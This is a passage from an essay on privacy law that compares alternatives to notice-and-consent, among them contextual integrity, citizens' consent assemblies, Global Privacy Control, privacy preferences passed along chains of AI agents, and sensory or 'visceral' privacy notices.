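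Frischmann and Rajtmajer object to tolerating consent that everybody knows is doubtful, since the law would still be changing people's rights without their agreement. Another possible objection is that the consent adds nothing if the duties provide all the protection. Solove answers that some people want to trade their data for discounts or have an app track their location, and a law that overrode every badly informed choice would have to micromanage their lives. That is a good reason to let people opt in and out. But for someone who never saw the notice, all the justification comes from the duties, and the law could impose them without calling it consent.

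Businesses would also complain that they could not tell in advance what was allowed. Solove wants this uncertainty to make them handle data cautiously, and would leave regulators to work out what is reasonable case by case. That could favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and an occasional fine, over a small shop that might give up a harmless use of data. The approach also depends on regulators having the staff to check. And because Solove designed murky consent for everyday transactions, it doesn't fit a bystander who has had no dealings with the organisation.

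### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a standard that also works for bystanders. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves.

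Suppose a patient shows a doctor a rash. The norms of medicine allow the doctor to describe it in confidence to a skin specialist who will help with the treatment. If the doctor sells the same description to a cosmetics company, the recipient and the terms are wrong, and a poster in the waiting room announcing the sale would not change that. Consent can be one of the terms, as when a patient agrees to let a medical school use a photograph of the rash, but many ordinary transfers of information don't need it.

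The theory also explains why linking data from many doorbells is worse than one householder recognising a courier. Linking the data sends it to a new recipient on terms that no visitor expects, even if the householder has put up a sticker.

One problem with relying on norms is that surveillance can change them. If every supermarket scanned faces for ten years, shoppers might come to regard it as normal. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms are only a starting point, and that people should then compare the old and new practices by how well they serve the values and purposes of the setting. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, quotes her view that privacy norms promote "the ends, purposes, and values around which these contexts are oriented". Face scanning that prevents attacks on shop staff might therefore be acceptable even though it is new, while selling footage of customers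 would not become acceptable just because shops had done it for years.

People will still disagree about what a setting is for. A shop's owner may think its purposes include learning which displays attract attention, while customers think it is just there to sell them nails. Contextual integrity makes such disagreements easier to describe, but somebody has to decide them.

### Necessity and who judges it

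A strong enough purpose can sometimes justify using data without consent, as the tribunal accepted when Bunnings scanned faces to protect its staff. A good moral argument for this is that a system that looks for violent repeat offenders cannot depend on their consent, because they would refuse, and that other customers also benefit from a safe shop. But since the scanning also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, it should be necessary for its purpose and proportionate to it. European law's test for legitimate interests includes similar requirements.

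The danger is that the organisation decides whether its own use of data is justified. Kochar and colleagues point out that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". Almost any data could be useful for that, so a requirement to collect only what is necessary excludes very little. For AI systems that carry out tasks, the researchers would measure necessity against the task the user has set. An assistant asked to transcribe a meeting needs the audio. It doesn't need to keep the recording to train the next version of the software, so the company would need separate permission for that.

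Their solution works well for the person who sets the task, but the other people in the meeting and people walking past a shop's camera didn't set one. For them, a regulator or court has to decide how broadly to describe the purpose. Solove warns regulators not to defer to organisations about what is reasonable. Before switching on a camera system, a company could be required to publish the problem it is trying to solve, the alternatives it considered and the error rate it expects. A regulator could later compare these with the results. This would make it much harder for the company to invent a justification afterwards, although the people it films would still have little say.

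### Letting the public decide

Legislatures can give the public more of a say by setting rules for everyone. Solove compares personal data with medicines and cars. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only if its benefits outweigh its known risks, and patients then choose among the approved drugs. Car buyers choose among models that must all meet minimum safety standards. A public authority could likewise test face-matching software before shops could use it, and legislators could ban some uses altogether, as Erie County did.

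One argument for deciding publicly is that data is often about several people. *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law* (Bougiakiotis, 2026) disputes the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company, for example, also reveals information about their siblings and children. Even a fully informed customer has no obvious right to decide for the whole family.

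Legislation can be slow, and elected politicians may know little more about a technology than their voters do. A majority may also approve a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority, so a statute that authorises face scanning needs limits that a wrongly identified person can enforce in court.

### How a consent assembly would work

The assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose are meant to give ordinary people the time and help to study a use of data before they decide on it. Governments have already used similar bodies, called citizens' assemblies, to discuss questions such as abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. An assembly on data would follow these steps:

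1. **Request.** A regulator or company submits a written description of the proposed use, the reasons for it and its possible effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, organises the assembly.
2. **Selection.** In an ordinary citizens' assembly, organisers invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then hold a lottery among those who volunteer, to choose perhaps 30 to 200 members who match the population in age, sex, income and similar respects. For a consent assembly, they might also balance people's attitudes to privacy.
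3. **Learning.** Members question the companies that want the data, as well as independent lawyers, engineers and campaign groups.
4. **Deliberation.** They discuss one purpose at a time, such as training image generators, in small groups and all together. A neutral facilitator guides the discussion, and members can negotiate conditions with the companies.
5. **Decision.** The assembly accepts the use, accepts it on conditions, or rejects it. It passes on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. Regulators and companies that don't follow a recommendation have to explain why.
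6. **Renewal.** If the technology or the law changes, new members consider the question again.

The researchers imagine a start-up that wants to buy photos from several websites to train an image generator. The websites' users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but nobody can trace everyone in the pictures. The assembly that decides on the request includes people who never uploaded a photo, since they may appear in other people's. A separate assembly of women and racialised people considers the risks to them. In the story, the members reject the request because users could not have foreseen the technology. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show what a real assembly would decide.

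There is evidence that such groups can agree. In a study the researchers cite, about three-quarters of the policies proposed in citizens' assemblies had more than 90% support. But the researchers admit that their plan would reduce individual choice, and suggest letting people opt out. Like Meta's objection form, an opt-out would protect account holders much better than people in somebody else's photos.

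Companies might also try to influence the members, and holding many assemblies would take a lot of time and money. The researchers would have neutral bodies organise the assemblies, hold some meetings online, and make decisions for each purpose of data use so that every company didn't need its own assembly. The 75% threshold also needs a fallback rule. If 60% of members favour a use and 40% oppose it, neither side has enough support for a recommendation. The default should then be to prohibit the use, because otherwise a company would benefit from the deadlock.

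Kyi and colleagues suggest that the GDPR might one day recognise assembly decisions as a new lawful basis. Until then, assemblies could recommend default settings that individuals could change. A doorbell camera, for example, might by default identify only people who live in the house, which would protect a courier who has no time to read or click anything.

### Refusing once for many websites

Individuals can also regain some control by automatically sending every website the same privacy preferences. Early attempts failed because companies could ignore them. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their practices in a form that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it. Do Not Track let users signal that they did not want to be tracked, but companies could choose whether to comply.

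Global Privacy Control is backed by law. When a user turns it on, the browser adds a short line of code to each request it sends to a website. In California, this signal legally counts as a request not to sell or share the user's personal information, and every browser must offer it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement cases. According to Kochar and colleagues, compliance is improving steadily but slowly.

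GPC lets people refuse once instead of hundreds of times, which spares them much of the work of reading notices. Kyi and colleagues object that it can't express finer choices, such as sharing one type of data with one kind of website. Solove also doubts that software can automate decisions that depend so much on context, but he accepts that automation is much easier for someone who wants to refuse everything. The signal therefore works better for refusing than for consenting.

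More detailed signals are on the way. In January 2026, the engineering body IEEE published a standard that lets people state their own privacy terms in machine-readable form. ProjectVRM, which promotes the standard, hopes it will satisfy a proposed GDPR article that would require websites to respect automated choices. None of these signals protects someone walking past a camera, because there is no browser to send them to the camera.

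### Passing a refusal from one AI agent to the next

On an ordinary website, the browser can attach the user's refusal to every request. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, often by delegating parts of the work to other agents. For example, an agent booking a trip may pass the user's name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first agent in the chain.

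Kochar and colleagues propose sending the user's preferences along the chain with the data. They sort the preferences into five categories:

- **Presence:** whether an agent may be installed or run in the background.
- **Collection:** what it may record about the user.
- **Use:** whether anyone may use the data for advertising or training, pass it on, or let employees read it.
- **Persistence:** whether the agent may stay active after finishing the task.
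- **Autonomy:** which decisions it may make without asking.

By default, agents could use only the data they needed for the task, and anything more would require the user's explicit permission. Agents also could not express preferences about data use for their users.

The researchers compared this standard with the documented controls in 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising, and only 6 of the 30 let them opt out of human review. Some "temporary" chats stayed on company servers for 24 hours to 30 days. The companies documented the default for 40% of the settings, so users often could not tell what would happen if they did nothing.

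The researchers also built eight working prototypes. In one, a patient asks an assistant about a blood pressure reading. Without preferences, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. With preferences turned on, it goes to none of them, and the patient gets the same answer. The prototypes show that agents can pass on a refusal without making the service worse, at least for the tasks they covered.

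This evidence doesn't show that companies will obey the signal. When a prototype searched eight technology publishers, those that honoured the signal stopped logging the requests, but the AI provider's log hardly changed. Users can inspect an agent that runs entirely on their own computer, but if it runs in the cloud they have to trust the company. The history of Do Not Track suggests that agents will also need legal rules and outside checks, not just a signal.

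### Why keep notices at all?

Susser argues that organisations would still have reason to post notices even if these other justifications work. People need to understand a great deal to give informed consent, because they are usually giving up rights, but they can make good use of a notice for other purposes while understanding much less. For example, someone who learns that a cloud storage service sends documents to another company can ask why, even if they could not explain the whole privacy policy.

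Susser's defence of notices assumes that the law already forbids clearly harmful practices. Notices can then help people with particular needs, such as an activist who wants to keep certain documents off a service. They can also tell people when to use other rights. A person who doesn't know that software helped decide their benefits claim has no reason to challenge how it did so.

Notices can help even people who never read them. Campaign groups have lawyers and engineers who can study a long policy and tell everyone else about any problems. Writing the notice can also make a company examine its conduct. The law professor Peter Swire found that after Congress required American banks and other financial institutions to send privacy notices, many of them investigated for the first time how data moved around their organisations. Many discovered practices they decided to change.

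A notice can also mislead people into feeling safe. In research that Susser cites, some people assumed that a website protected their privacy because it had a privacy policy. He accepts that defending notices could give companies moral cover, but argues that regulators should judge companies by the risks and harms of what they do, no matter how well they describe it. Companies would then have less reason to write notices for their lawyers and could write shorter ones for their customers.

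### Notices that people can hear or feel

A better notice doesn't have to use words. *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (Calo, 2012) defends "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product. For example, electric cars can make an artificial engine noise so pedestrians hear them coming. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that phone cameras make a shutter sound so people would know someone had photographed them.

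Calo also describes ways to make people more careful about what they disclose. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people answered personal questions more honestly on a brightly coloured page headed "How BAD R U???" than on a formal one. A website that collects sensitive information could therefore use a formal design to make visitors more cautious. Calo observes that children's websites, by contrast, tend to be among the most casual online.

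Calo also suggests showing people what is happening to them. Each advertising network tracking a user could put a cartoon figure on the screen, which the user could click to opt out. The figure would be much harder to miss than a sentence in a privacy policy, and he thinks people may not tune out an experience as quickly as a repeated message.

Visceral notice can change how people behave without telling them anything true. In one study Calo cites, people paid for coffee more often when there was a picture of eyes nearby. In another, people trusted a website more when an animated character seemed to be monitoring them, which is not the effect a warning should have. Calo argues that notices should still convey useful information, so a cartoon figure should appear only when a network really is tracking the user. Even then, a sound or a figure can't explain how long a company will keep the data,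 so people would also need words.

### Complaining, staying away and holding operators to their word

Different kinds of notice suit different moments. On the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011), Calo distinguished between warning people, notifying them and reporting to the public. A shop that scans faces could do all three. It could warn customers at the door, which would give them a chance to stay away. It could notify people when it added them to a watchlist, so that anyone wrongly listed could object. It could also publish how many false matches the system made each year, which would help a regulator decide whether the scanning was still proportionate.

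A notice can help people complain only if it names the operator and gives contact details. A customer who was stopped by mistake could then ask for the recording and take the case to a regulator. A sign that reads only "Smart cameras in use" gives the customer no way to find out who runs the system or what it was doing.

People who want to avoid a system need the information early enough to act on it, and they need somewhere else to go. For example, a library could mark the reading room where it is testing cameras and keep another room free of them. Readers who cared could use the second room without explaining why.

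A specific notice also gives outsiders something to check. If a shop's sign reads "We delete unmatched faces immediately" and an inspector finds a month of them on its server, the shop has misled its customers, and in the United States the FTC can treat that as deception. But Solove reports that most of the few lawsuits customers have brought for breach of a privacy notice have faltered, and that courts still don't agree on whether such notices are contracts. *Privacy as Contract?* (Hartzog and Solove, 2026) argues that contract law currently lacks the right tools for privacy, so this kind of enforcement depends mainly on regulators.

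Companies can make their notices harder to enforce by writing them vaguely, but the law can require a notice to include details such as the purpose, the recipients and the deletion date. A company would then break the law by omitting these details or stating them falsely.
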